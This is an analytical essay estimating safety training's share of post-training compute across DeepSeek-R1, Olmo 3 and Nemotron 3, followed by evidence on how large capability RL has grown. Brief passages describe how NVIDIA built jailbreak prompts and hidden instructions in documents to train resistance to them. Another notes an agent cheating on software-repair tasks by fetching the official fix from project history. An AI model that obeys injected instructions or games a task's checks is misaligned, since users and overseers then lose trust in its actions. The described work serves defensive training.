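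For R1, reinforcement learning's share is much larger when measured in GPU-hours than in FLOP. Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion FLOP, or 3 × 10²⁴. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI put the chip time for this at 2.66 million H800-hours. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, but only about 0.2% to 0.4% as many FLOP. The whole R1 programme, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of the chip time for pretraining.

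By those numbers, R1-Zero's training ran at only 1% to 4% of the chips' peak speed, depending on the number format assumed for the peak, which is below Epoch AI's range. The rollouts may have been longer than assumed, which would make the FLOP estimate too low. An average of about 9,000 tokens, which is possible given the length of R1's reasoning on hard problems, would bring utilization up to 5%. DeepSeek's system also had to load and unload several models in turn at every round of training, so the chips may have spent a lot of time idle.

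A much larger figure for R1's reinforcement learning has circulated since early 2025. Soon after the release, before DeepSeek had disclosed its batch sizes or costs, Erdil estimated that the reasoning training took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of V3's pretraining compute. He assumed 8,000 steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 rollouts per question and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, or about 2 trillion tokens in total, and 8 FLOP per parameter per token. He allotted 4 of those 8 FLOP to generation, instead of the usual 2, because looking back over earlier tokens takes unusually large amounts of compute in DeepSeek's design. He did not count a reference model. His formula was sound, and 8 is close to the 10 used above.

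Erdil's estimate was off because it assumed too large a batch. His figures imply 65,536 rollouts per step, while DeepSeek later reported 512, or 128 times fewer. He took those figures from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation, but the only alternative he mentioned would have halved the result. With the disclosed batch size and 10,400 steps, his formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute.

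His dollar estimate was closer than his FLOP estimate, which was about a hundred times too high. He guessed that the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million in chip time, 3.4 times DeepSeek's figure of $294,000. He had assumed that reinforcement learning would use the chips about as well as pretraining did, at around 23% of peak speed. The real run had far fewer rollouts and much lower utilization than he assumed, and these two errors partly cancelled out in the dollar estimate.

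The safety share depends heavily on which total is used. Dividing the 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of safety training by Erdil's original estimate would give a share below 0.01%, about thirty times smaller than the share calculated from DeepSeek's own batch sizes. Epoch AI later used Erdil's 20% figure as a possible baseline for the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1, while warning that the two models might differ. The disclosed figures lower that baseline too.

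## What do other published training recipes show?

Safety probably accounted for less than 1% of DeepSeek-R1's post-training compute, but one model is weak evidence of common practice. Two other developers publish enough detail for outsiders to count their training examples. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, releases the full training data for its Olmo models, and NVIDIA describes each collection of data used for its Nemotron models. Safety makes up between about 0.6% and 10% of the examples in their recent supervised and preference data. Ai2's reinforcement learning data has no safety category. NVIDIA used 21 environments in one reinforcement learning run, two of them for safety. An environment is a set of tasks together with the program or model that scores the attempts.

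The table counts only what the developers label as safety. The figures come from *Olmo 3* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and the baseline is Tülu 3, Ai2's 2024 recipe. An (s) marks a figure the developer states, and a (c) marks one calculated from stated figures.

| Model and stage | Total | Labelled safety | Share | Safety reward in RL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, supervised | about 1 million (s) | about 110,000 (c) | about 11% (c) | n/a |
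| Tülu 3, RL | about 10,000 prompts (s) | none | 0% (c) | No |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised | 2,268,468 (s) | 89,642 (c) | 4.0% (c) | n/a |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, supervised | 2,253,916 (s) | 86,224 (c) | 3.8% (c) | n/a |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference | 200,000 (s) | 11,881 (c) | 5.9% (c) | n/a |
| Olmo 3 Think, RL | 104,869 prompts (s) | none | 0% (c) | No separate one |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised | 2,152,112 (s) | 110,295 (c) | 5.1% (c) | n/a |
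| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference | 259,922 (s) | 26,671 (c) | 10.3% (c) | n/a |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, RL | 171,950 prompts (s) | none | 0% (c) | No separate one |
| Nemotron 3 Super, supervised | over 7 million (s) | about 45,000 (s) | about 0.6% (c) | n/a |
| Nemotron 3 Super, main RL run | 21 environments (s) | 2 environments (s) | 9.5% of environments (c) | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, supervised | at least 8.9 million (c) | about 135,000 (s) | at most 1.5% (c) | n/a |
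| Nemotron 3 Ultra, main RL run | 15 domains (c) | 1 domain (s) | 1 in 15 domains (c) | Yes |

The safety count for Tülu 3 is inferred from Olmo 3. Ai2 reused Tülu 3's safety prompts for Olmo 3, and Olmo 3 Instruct includes about 110,000 prompts from the same kind of source. Lambert gives the totals for Tülu 3 in round numbers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, the model between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, trained on a version of the Tülu 3 data with 939,104 prompts. The safety share of that total would be nearly 12%. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists reinforcement learning datasets only for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check.

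If that inference is right, safety's share of Ai2's supervised data fell by about half in a year, even though Ai2 removed no safety data. Ai2 added other data, including about 311,000 examples of verifiable reasoning, 228,000 of tool use and 160,000 logic puzzles.

NVIDIA's lower figures are less certain because a developer can train on a small dataset many times. NVIDIA did this for Nano, an earlier model in the family (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). If it used Super's 45,000 safety examples five times each, and the total of 7 million includes repeats, their share was about 3%. For Nano, NVIDIA chose the amount of each kind of data by estimating how much the model needed to do its best on that task alone. Under that rule, a small safety share could mean that the model learned to pass the safety tests from few examples.

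Ultra's total is a minimum. NVIDIA's counts for mathematics, competitive programming, chip design, command-line work and code for its own chips add up to 8.9 million examples, and the training data included others. Safety's share can also be estimated in tokens for this model. Its supervised training processed about 70 billion tokens (204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens, then 19,200 of 515,000). If the safety examples averaged about 1,420 tokens, like the general examples in R1's data, one pass through all 135,000 would account for about 0.3% of the tokens processed.

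### Safety in supervised and preference data only

Olmo 3 Think, Ai2's reasoning model, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training with DPO, then reinforcement learning. All of the data labelled safety is in the first two stages. It comes from three public collections of harmful requests, attempts to trick a model, and requests it should decline for other reasons.

Safety's 4% share of the supervised examples for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model shrinks when measured in tokens. If the mathematics and coding examples averaged 6,500 tokens and all others averaged 1,420, as in R1's data, the whole set contained about 11.5 billion tokens, and 127 million of them (1.1%) were in safety examples. The real lengths may differ, but the worked solutions would have to be much shorter than R1's for safety's share to reach 4%.

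Reinforcement learning lowers the share again. Ai2's prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and the rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Ai2 didn't run a reference copy, so each token took about 8 FLOP per parameter where R1's took 10. Ai2 tried each prompt eight times when it filtered out the easy ones. If it also used eight rollouts per prompt in training, one pass through the prompts produced about 840,000 rollouts and 8.4 billion tokens. The compute, in FLOP per parameter, would be roughly:

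- supervised fine-tuning: 11.5 billion tokens × 2 passes × 6 = 138 billion
- reinforcement learning: 8.4 billion tokens × 8 = 67 billion
- safety, all within supervised fine-tuning: 127 million tokens × 2 passes × 6 = 1.5 billion

Safety accounts for about 0.7% of the two stages combined. Including preference training, which was smaller, would not change that share much. With three passes of reinforcement learning instead of one, the share would be under 0.5%. When a developer keeps safety out of reinforcement learning, each additional reinforcement learning step reduces safety's share.

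Ai2 extended a run in this way when it trained the 32B version for 750 steps, released it, and then continued to 2,300 steps to make Olmo 3.1 Think. The result is a reason not to read too much into safety's share of compute. The model's score on Ai2's own safety tests rose only from 64.8 to 68.8 between supervised fine-tuning and the first release, then rose to 83.6 during the extra training.

Reinforcement learning could have raised the safety score for at least two reasons. First, about 7,100 of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's supervised data, which contained safety prompts, and a judge model scored the answers for quality, so a sensible refusal could have earned a reward as general chat. Those prompts make up 6.8% of the reinforcement learning prompts, and anywhere from almost none to a fair number of them could be safety prompts. Second, better reasoning may have helped the model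 recognize harmful requests, as OpenAI suggested for o1. The effect isn't universal, since reinforcement learning raised the safety score of the 32B Instruct model from 88.9 to 89.5 but lowered that of the 7B Instruct model from 89.9 to 87.6.

Safety's share of Olmo 3 Think is probably even smaller when measured in chip time, because supervised fine-tuning, which contains the safety examples, uses its chips more efficiently than reinforcement learning does. For the 32B model's reinforcement learning, Ai2 used 20 servers to generate rollouts and 8 to train on them, and the training servers spent 75% of their time waiting. In a test of the improved system, the chips generating text ran at about 1% of their peak speed, close to the 1% to 4% estimated earlier for R1-Zero.

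### Safety inside the main reinforcement learning run

NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3 Super safety training in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the supervised data, it assigned each prompt a type of response, such as offering helpline information, refusing with a short explanation, or answering the harmless part of a request and ignoring the rest. A model then wrote a short chain of thought about what made the prompt risky, followed by an answer of the assigned type.

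The main reinforcement learning run trained on 37 datasets in 21 environments at once. Two of the environments were for safety. One trained the model not to refuse requests that only look dangerous, and the other trained it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. To find hard jailbreaks, NVIDIA repeatedly modified prompts, tested them on an early version of Super, and kept those that often succeeded.

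NVIDIA mixed the environments because training on one at a time made the model much worse at the others. This is a practical reason to include safety in the main run, since a model trained only on coding for thousands of steps could lose some of what it learned about refusing.

Each step used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 rollouts. NVIDIA lists the environments but not how many prompts each one had, so any figure for the safety share of the run is only an illustration. If every environment supplied the same number of prompts, the two safety environments would supply about 24 prompts and 390 rollouts per step, or 9.5% of the total. At the response lengths in R1's data, those rollouts would contain about 2% of the tokens. At 390 safety rollouts per step, the run would match R1's estimated 17,000 in fewer than 50 steps.

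Under this arrangement, the safety share stays roughly constant as the run gets longer, because each new batch contains some safety prompts. The share also depends on filtering. NVIDIA dropped prompts that the supervised model already answered correctly every time, so if supervised fine-tuning has worked well, many ordinary safety prompts will be removed, and the developer has to invent harder attacks to have safety prompts left to train on.

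Two later stages also affect Super's total. The first trained the model to repair real software, with a reward that depended only on whether the repaired code passed the tests. NVIDIA ran this stage separately because its slow rollouts would have held up the others. It adds a lot of capability compute and no explicit safety reward. The last stage was RLHF, with a reward model that followed written principles, some of them about safety. NVIDIA also used this reward model throughout the main run. It started from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, so scoring takes a lot of compute, and how much of that compute counts as safety depends on how often the safety principles applied.

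For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA doubled the rollouts per step to 8,192 and extended the run to more domains. It then found that each domain supplied so few examples per batch that the learning signal became diluted, so it trained more than ten specialist copies of the model as teachers. The main model generated one attempt per prompt, and the relevant teacher scored every token, which gives far more information than a single score for the whole attempt.

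One of Ultra's teachers specializes in safety for agents. In its training tasks, a user makes a harmless request that requires reading a document, such as a résumé or a support ticket, and the document contains a hidden instruction to take some other action. A program checks whether the model took that action. NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Super repeatedly rewrite the hidden instructions until the smaller Nano model followed them.

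All of the compute for that teacher counts toward the narrow safety share, so the compute for the other teachers should be counted too. The supervised data for the general reasoning teacher alone came to 40 billion tokens, more than half as many as in the main model's supervised training, and 92.5% of it was science, mathematics and code. Leaving out the teachers changes Ultra's share in the same way leaving out R1-Zero changes R1's. NVIDIA has kept this approach in its newest models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes again using reinforcement learning to prepare a model from which to make specialist teachers.

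### How far the labels can be trusted

A model may have had safety training even if its published list of training tasks doesn't mention safety. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the overview paper for the Nemotron 3 family, lists mathematics, coding, search, chat and several other subjects for reinforcement learning, and ends with "and more". The list doesn't include safety, yet Super, a model in that family, had two safety environments. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, divides reinforcement learning into reasoning, general and agentic kinds. Safety prompts could easily be part of the general kind, and a count by label would miss them.

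Some training clearly bears on safety but is labeled as something else. While teaching Ultra to repair software, NVIDIA noticed that an agent could cheat by looking up the official repair in the project's later history, so it deleted that history and blocked the commands that could download it again. Another Ultra teacher model learned not to answer when unsure, which NVIDIA classified as instruction following and factuality. On a test of whether a model avoids making up answers, the main model scored 4.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 46.3 after reinforcement learning and 78.7 after learning from the teachers. Counting that work as honesty training would raise Ultra's safety share, perhaps by a lot.

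Training labeled as safety can also have little to do with harm. For most of Olmo 3's preference data, Ai2 took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, without asking a judge which was better. For the Think model, it did this with safety prompts too. Training on those pairs makes the model answer more like the larger Qwen model. This may include refusing more sensibly, but the stage was meant to improve reasoning.

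Another weakness of counting examples is that many of them repeat a prompt. Ai2 kept 16 solutions to each mathematics problem in one large collection, so the collection's 753,000 examples cover only about 47,000 problems. Safety's share of distinct prompts is therefore well above its 4% share of examples, though its share of tokens is probably well below 4%.

Neither Ai2 nor NVIDIA is among the largest spenders on training frontier models. Ai2 stopped training Olmo 3.1 at 2,300 steps because it ran out of compute, although the model was still improving. A richer developer with the same recipe would have continued, and its safety share would have been lower than Ai2's. But it could also afford much more safety data and more environments like the two in Super, so we can't tell from these recipes even whether the largest developers' safety share is higher or lower.

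### Learning safety from another model

Much of the safety behaviour in these models comes from other developers' models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. For example, DeepSeek-R1 generated the chains of thought and answers for the safety prompts in Olmo 3 Think's supervised data. If the teacher model has already learned to refuse a request for a weapon and explain why, the student can learn to do the same without a safety reward model or any reinforcement learning of its own.

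Training on R1's safety responses can save fewer FLOP than one might expect. At 1,420 tokens per answer, R1 used about 0.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to write the safety responses for the 7B model, and two passes of training on them took about 1.1 × 10¹⁹. The total of 2 × 10¹⁹ is about half of the 4.4 × 10¹⁹ estimated for R1's own safety training, even though R1 is a much larger model. Ai2 mainly avoided the work of deciding what a good answer looks like, for which DeepSeek needed 106,000 labelled responses and a separate reward model.

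Safety training can take almost no separate compute when ordinary training data already contains refusals. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used open models from OpenAI and Qwen to generate responses to large collections of real user conversations. Some of those users probably asked for things that those models were trained to refuse. The refusals would then have become part of Nano's general chat data, with no safety label and almost no extra compute.

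A student model learns only what its teacher's answers show, and worked algebra solutions don't show how the teacher would handle a request for a nerve agent. OpenThinker3-7B, which was trained purely by imitation on long solutions from a Qwen reasoning model, scored 31.6 on Ai2's safety tests. Olmo 3 Think 7B learned from much of the same mathematics, coding and science collection, but its supervised data also included chat and safety prompts. It scored 65.8 at the end of supervised fine-tuning. The two models differ in other ways, so the safety prompts may not explain the whole gap.

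Student models can also pick up unwanted habits from their teacher models. NVIDIA found that some teachers' answers favored particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and it removed examples with phrases such as "our nation" and "our values". Ai2 similarly filtered out chains of thought that reflected Chinese political values. Refusals are harder to screen this way, because a student model should refuse some requests, and a phrase filter can't separate appropriate refusals from overly cautious ones.

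## How large has capability reinforcement learning become since 2024?

At the developers that spend the most on training, capability RL probably makes up most of post-training, so its size largely determines what share a given amount of safety training represents. These developers seldom report that size in FLOP. If they disclose anything, they usually compare RL with pretraining. The available comparisons, some from developers and some calculated by outsiders, range from less than 0.01% of pretraining for one model in early 2025 to more than 100% for another in February 2026, and they don't all use the same unit.

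### The record from January 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that "the amount being spent on the second, RL stage is small for all players". He said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. He knew what Anthropic spent but could only guess about the others, and he may have meant the dollar figures as round examples. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which is within his range of $0.1 million to $1 million.

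Epoch AI estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as the largest training runs of the time used. It based this on DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, which cost about $6 million. But R1's whole programme cost $294,000 and used only about 2 × 10²² FLOP. At that rate, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 5 × 10²⁵ at the rate for V3's pretraining. If a company as inefficient at RL as DeepSeek was then spent equal sums on RL and pretraining, its RL would use only about a seventh as much compute as its pretraining.

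OpenAI's best-known statement about the growth of RL is a chart from the April 2025 livestream that introduced its o3 model. The chart plots accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam against training compute, and shows the final o3 using ten times as much compute as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The presenters didn't say which compute they meant. Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly the reasoning training alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25%. A model trained with that little compute in total, pretraining included, could hardly process the questions. The chart therefore shows how fast RL compute grew, but not its absolute amount or its ratio to pretraining compute.

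NVIDIA and Microsoft published enough for outsiders to work out a ratio. NVIDIA reported that the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model with 253 billion parameters, took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

NVIDIA built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the RL stage used about 0.4% as much compute as pretraining. The 30% is a figure for large pretraining runs. Epoch AI elsewhere assumed 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, which would put the ratio between 0.06% and 0.25%.

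The RL stage was much smaller for Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Microsoft described 90 steps with 64 problems each and eight attempts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts. Epoch AI estimated from a graph that rollouts averaged about 10,000 tokens, which gives 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. At 10 FLOP per parameter per token, as in the earlier estimates for R1, the total would be 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Either total is under 0.01% of pretraining compute.

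Both models score well with so little reinforcement learning (RL) because Llama-Nemotron was distilled from R1 and Phi-4-reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Their ratios are therefore poor evidence about a developer with no stronger model to copy, and it is hard to infer from a good benchmark score how much RL went into a model.

In June 2025, the industry analysis *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) still described spending on RL as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. But it also put the compute going to RL that year in the tens of thousands of GPUs, which seems larger than that description suggests. If a developer ran 30,000 H100s for 90 days at 10% of their peak speed, it would use about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run. A single model would probably get only part of that, because a lab's RL chips also run experiments and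 other projects.

A month later, in July 2025, xAI said Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and ten times as much RL compute as the reasoning version of Grok 3. This was the first claim of parity from a leading developer, but it is hard to reconcile with other evidence. If Grok 4's pretraining was about the size of Grok 3's, then RL for Grok 3 had already reached a tenth of pretraining in February 2025. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts Grok 3 above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a tenth would be at least 10²⁵ FLOP. That is ten to a hundred times the 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP it gives as typical of reasoning training at the time. xAI may have scaled up RL earlier than its competitors. It may also have measured compute in chip time, which makes RL look larger than measuring it in FLOP does.

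DeepSeek made a more modest claim in December 2025, when it reported that the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with 5.5% in GPU-hours for the R1 programme. If DeepSeek measured V3.2 against the original V3 pretraining run of 2.66 million GPU-hours, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, about 1.8 times as many as R1. This looks more like a doubling within a year than tenfold growth every few months, though DeepSeek stated only a lower bound and has fewer chips than the large American companies.

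In February 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, said that it had used more compute on its coding model Composer 1.5 after pretraining than during it. Exceeding pretraining compute is easier when the base model took little compute to pretrain. Matching the pretraining of a model like V3 takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while matching a run the size of Grok 3's takes over thirty times as much. Almost unlimited practice on tasks that a program can check is also clearly useful for a coding model, and its developer has less reason to train it for broad knowledge of the world.

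| Date | Subject | Developer's statement | Outsiders' inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | All developers | RL spending is small (Amodei) | Well below 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch AI) |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 10 times o1's training compute | The chart shows RL only (Epoch AI) |
| Spring 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours of RL | Under 1% of pretraining FLOP (Epoch AI) |
| Spring 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | 90 steps, about 46,000 rollouts | Under 0.01% of pretraining FLOP (Epoch AI) |
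| June 2025 | Leading labs | None | RL spending small next to pretraining (Patel and AJ) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | RL about equal to pretraining | None |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training over 10% of pretraining cost | None |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | More compute after pretraining than in it | None |

The last two statements cover all of post-training, so RL's share is somewhat smaller. The series also mixes general models with a specialist one, and large developers with small ones. It supports the view that the highest ratios rose steeply during 2025, but a trend line fitted to the points would be meaningless.

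### The forecast that RL would reach the ceiling

Epoch AI's analyst Josh You used the jump in RL compute from o1 to o3 to forecast when its growth would have to slow. If RL compute grows tenfold every three to five months, it soon matches the largest training runs. Developers then lack the chips to keep multiplying it by ten, so it can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year. He expected the two growth rates to converge by about 2026.

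The date follows from a short calculation. Tenfold growth every four months amounts to three powers of ten a year. Fourfold growth a year amounts to 0.6 of a power of ten. The gap therefore closes by 2.4 powers of ten a year:

years until RL meets the ceiling = (powers of ten between them) / 2.4

The estimated scale of reasoning training rests partly on an early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, which is 2.2 orders of magnitude below a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting from January 2025, that gap would close in about 11 months, at the end of the year.

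The estimate for R1 later turned out to be far too high. If we start from about 10²² FLOP, roughly what R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took, the gap is a factor of 10,000 and closes in about 20 months, in September 2026. At the slower pace of a tenfold increase every five months, it closes in the spring of 2027. The correction doesn't overturn the forecast, because growth this fast makes up for a hundredfold error in less than a year. R1 was also not the only example You used. Llama-Nemotron, at 10²³ FLOP, was another, and he thought that o1 and especially o3 could have used more than either.

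The growth rate is the weaker assumption. It comes from a single pair of models, and the first tenfold increase in a new kind of training takes the least compute. Josh You himself named several things that could slow it down. Suitable problems might run out, and RL might carry over poorly to subjects where a program can't check the answer. Developers may also have to run many experiments to find out which problems and rewards work, and estimates of the final run don't include the compute for those experiments.

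If xAI's claim for Grok 4 is right, at least one developer got near the ceiling, the size of the largest runs anywhere, earlier than You's forecast implied. DeepSeek had passed 10% of its pretraining cost by the end of 2025 but gave no sign of having matched it. Composer 1.5 passed its base model's pretraining, but this doesn't show that Cursor reached the ceiling. The forecast was probably right that the period of tenfold jumps would be short. It is still unknown whether RL at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has reached the scale of pretraining.

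### Indirect evidence from 2026

Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers. Early in 2026, its head of product for agents and reinforcement learning environments, Chetan Rane, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

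This figure describes what customers order from Scale AI, which doesn't show how much compute they use. A developer might pay for months of work on a simulated banking website and then run a few thousand rollouts in it, or a few million. The comparison also leaves out most of pretraining, because developers collect web text themselves. At a company like Scale AI, RL work probably displaced writing example answers and ranking responses. The figure is therefore better evidence of a shift within post-training, from imitation and preferences to RL, than of a change relative to pretraining. Rane said that RL needs much more compute than earlier kinds of training, but gave no amount.

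OpenAI published a very different kind of evidence on 22 November 2026. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argued that developers should track and compare how well their base models predict text. OpenAI released this number for 13 of its own models, going back to GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, the average over all tokens of

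−log(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The loss then barely changed for almost three years. The newsletter thezvi listed the data points and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. On the first line, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until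 February 2026, or about 0.07 in total, slightly less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. After February 2026, it falls by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, so if their base models were about equally good, the gains must have come after pretraining. The newsletter concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. This reading is reasonable and fits the growth of RL described above, but there are several reasons not to turn it into an estimate of compute.

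The measurement may hide some progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the newsletter raised the concern that the numbers don't correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss of an equally good model rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. That difference could hide much of the change between the two models. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model directly with OpenAI's only because it used the same tokenizer and test data. The researcher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test set was small.

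When GPT-5.2 came out, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had made improvements across the board, including in pretraining, but declined to say which training methods it had used. Google's researchers had said much the same about Gemini 3 Pro a month earlier. Clark's remark and the flat loss can both be accurate. A company can improve pretraining by reaching the same loss with a smaller model or less compute, and can improve a model's knowledge of medicine or law without changing how well it predicts OpenAI's own code.

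Even a perfectly flat line would be weak evidence of the size of RL, because reasoning models also gain from thinking longer before they answer and from using tools, neither of which takes compute during training. Pachocki also regards RL, like prompting and fine-tuning, as a way to bring out intelligence that pretraining has already put into the model. If he is right, a small amount of RL could produce a large gain. R1-Zero, for example, learned to reason with less than half a percent of the FLOP used to pretrain V3.

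Trouble with pretraining may also explain the flat stretch. In *gw's Shortform*, a collection of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI improved suddenly in 2026 because it fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offered this as the hypothesis to beat, without claiming to be certain. It is compatible with OpenAI's own explanation. According to The Free Press Journal, the company attributed the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

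If gw is right, pretraining compute at OpenAI was flat or grew slowly during 2024 and 2025 while RL compute grew at least tenfold, so the ratio of RL to pretraining would have risen fast. In 2026 the ratio could have stopped rising, or even fallen, because pretraining was growing again. For example, if RL compute triples in a year while pretraining compute grows fivefold, a ratio of 50% drops to 30%. The ratio in late 2026 could therefore be lower than the high ratios claimed in 2025.

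Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning RL later than OpenAI. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist compared the two companies' scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger asked whether Anthropic's speedup came later simply because it began large-scale reasoning RL later.

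METR investigated Anthropic's speed-up with access to internal data and instead attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against a sudden jump in Anthropic's total training compute, but the company could have moved compute from pretraining to RL without changing how fast the total grew. Outsiders can't check whether it did from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

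### What a scaling law from chess implies

A developer with a fixed budget wants the split between pretraining and RL that gives the best final model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) describes experiments to find that split. Running them at the size of a modern language model would mean paying for dozens of full training runs, so Shen, Li, Rahman and colleagues used small models that play chess.

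Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained in the same stages as a language model. In pretraining they learned to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. In supervised fine-tuning they learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, as a chess equivalent of a chain of thought. For reinforcement learning the researchers used puzzles with one best move at each step, and rewarded the model only if it found every move of the solution.

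The researchers took models of four sizes, stopped pretraining at different points, and ran RL from each of those points, for 36 combinations in all. A simple formula described the results:

R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt, L is its loss at the end of pretraining, C is the compute used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term means that a model that predicts human moves better after pretraining also solves more puzzles after RL. The second means that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, g, to R. The value of g was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining, so they gained more from the same increase in RL compute.

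The best split shifts toward RL as the budget grows. At first, extra compute helps more in pretraining, because a weak model rarely solves a puzzle and so rarely earns a reward to learn from. As the loss nears its floor, each further doubling of pretraining compute brings a smaller improvement, while each doubling of RL compute still adds about 0.3 × g. For the model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of total compute at the best split rose from 5% to 32%. When the researchers also used the fitted formula to choose the model size, the best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Ignoring the small supervised stage, these last two shares correspond to RL-to-pretraining ratios of about 25% and 39%.

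This line is weak evidence that RL now exceeds pretraining at the frontier, because the budgets in the study only went up to 10²¹ FLOP, while the largest language models were already above 10²⁶ in 2025. Extending the line that far means extrapolating across at least five powers of ten, which is more than the whole range the study covered.

The formula also can't hold that far. The researchers chose a straight line because most of their runs were too short to show where RL levels off, and they described it as an approximation to the early part of an S-shaped curve. If a model solved 30% of the puzzles after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL and gained 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase, the formula would predict that it solves 120% of them at 10²⁶ FLOP. The returns to RL must shrink before that point, and the best share might then level off or fall.

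The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on the goal. When the researchers gave a model 16 attempts at each chess puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, RL helped the larger models very little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A company that wants reliable first answers would choose a different split from one that can run many attempts and check them. Chess is also an unusually favorable case for RL, since the pretraining data, the puzzles and the final test all cover the same game. A language model's pretraining has to cover thousands of subjects, many of which have no puzzles with checkable answers.

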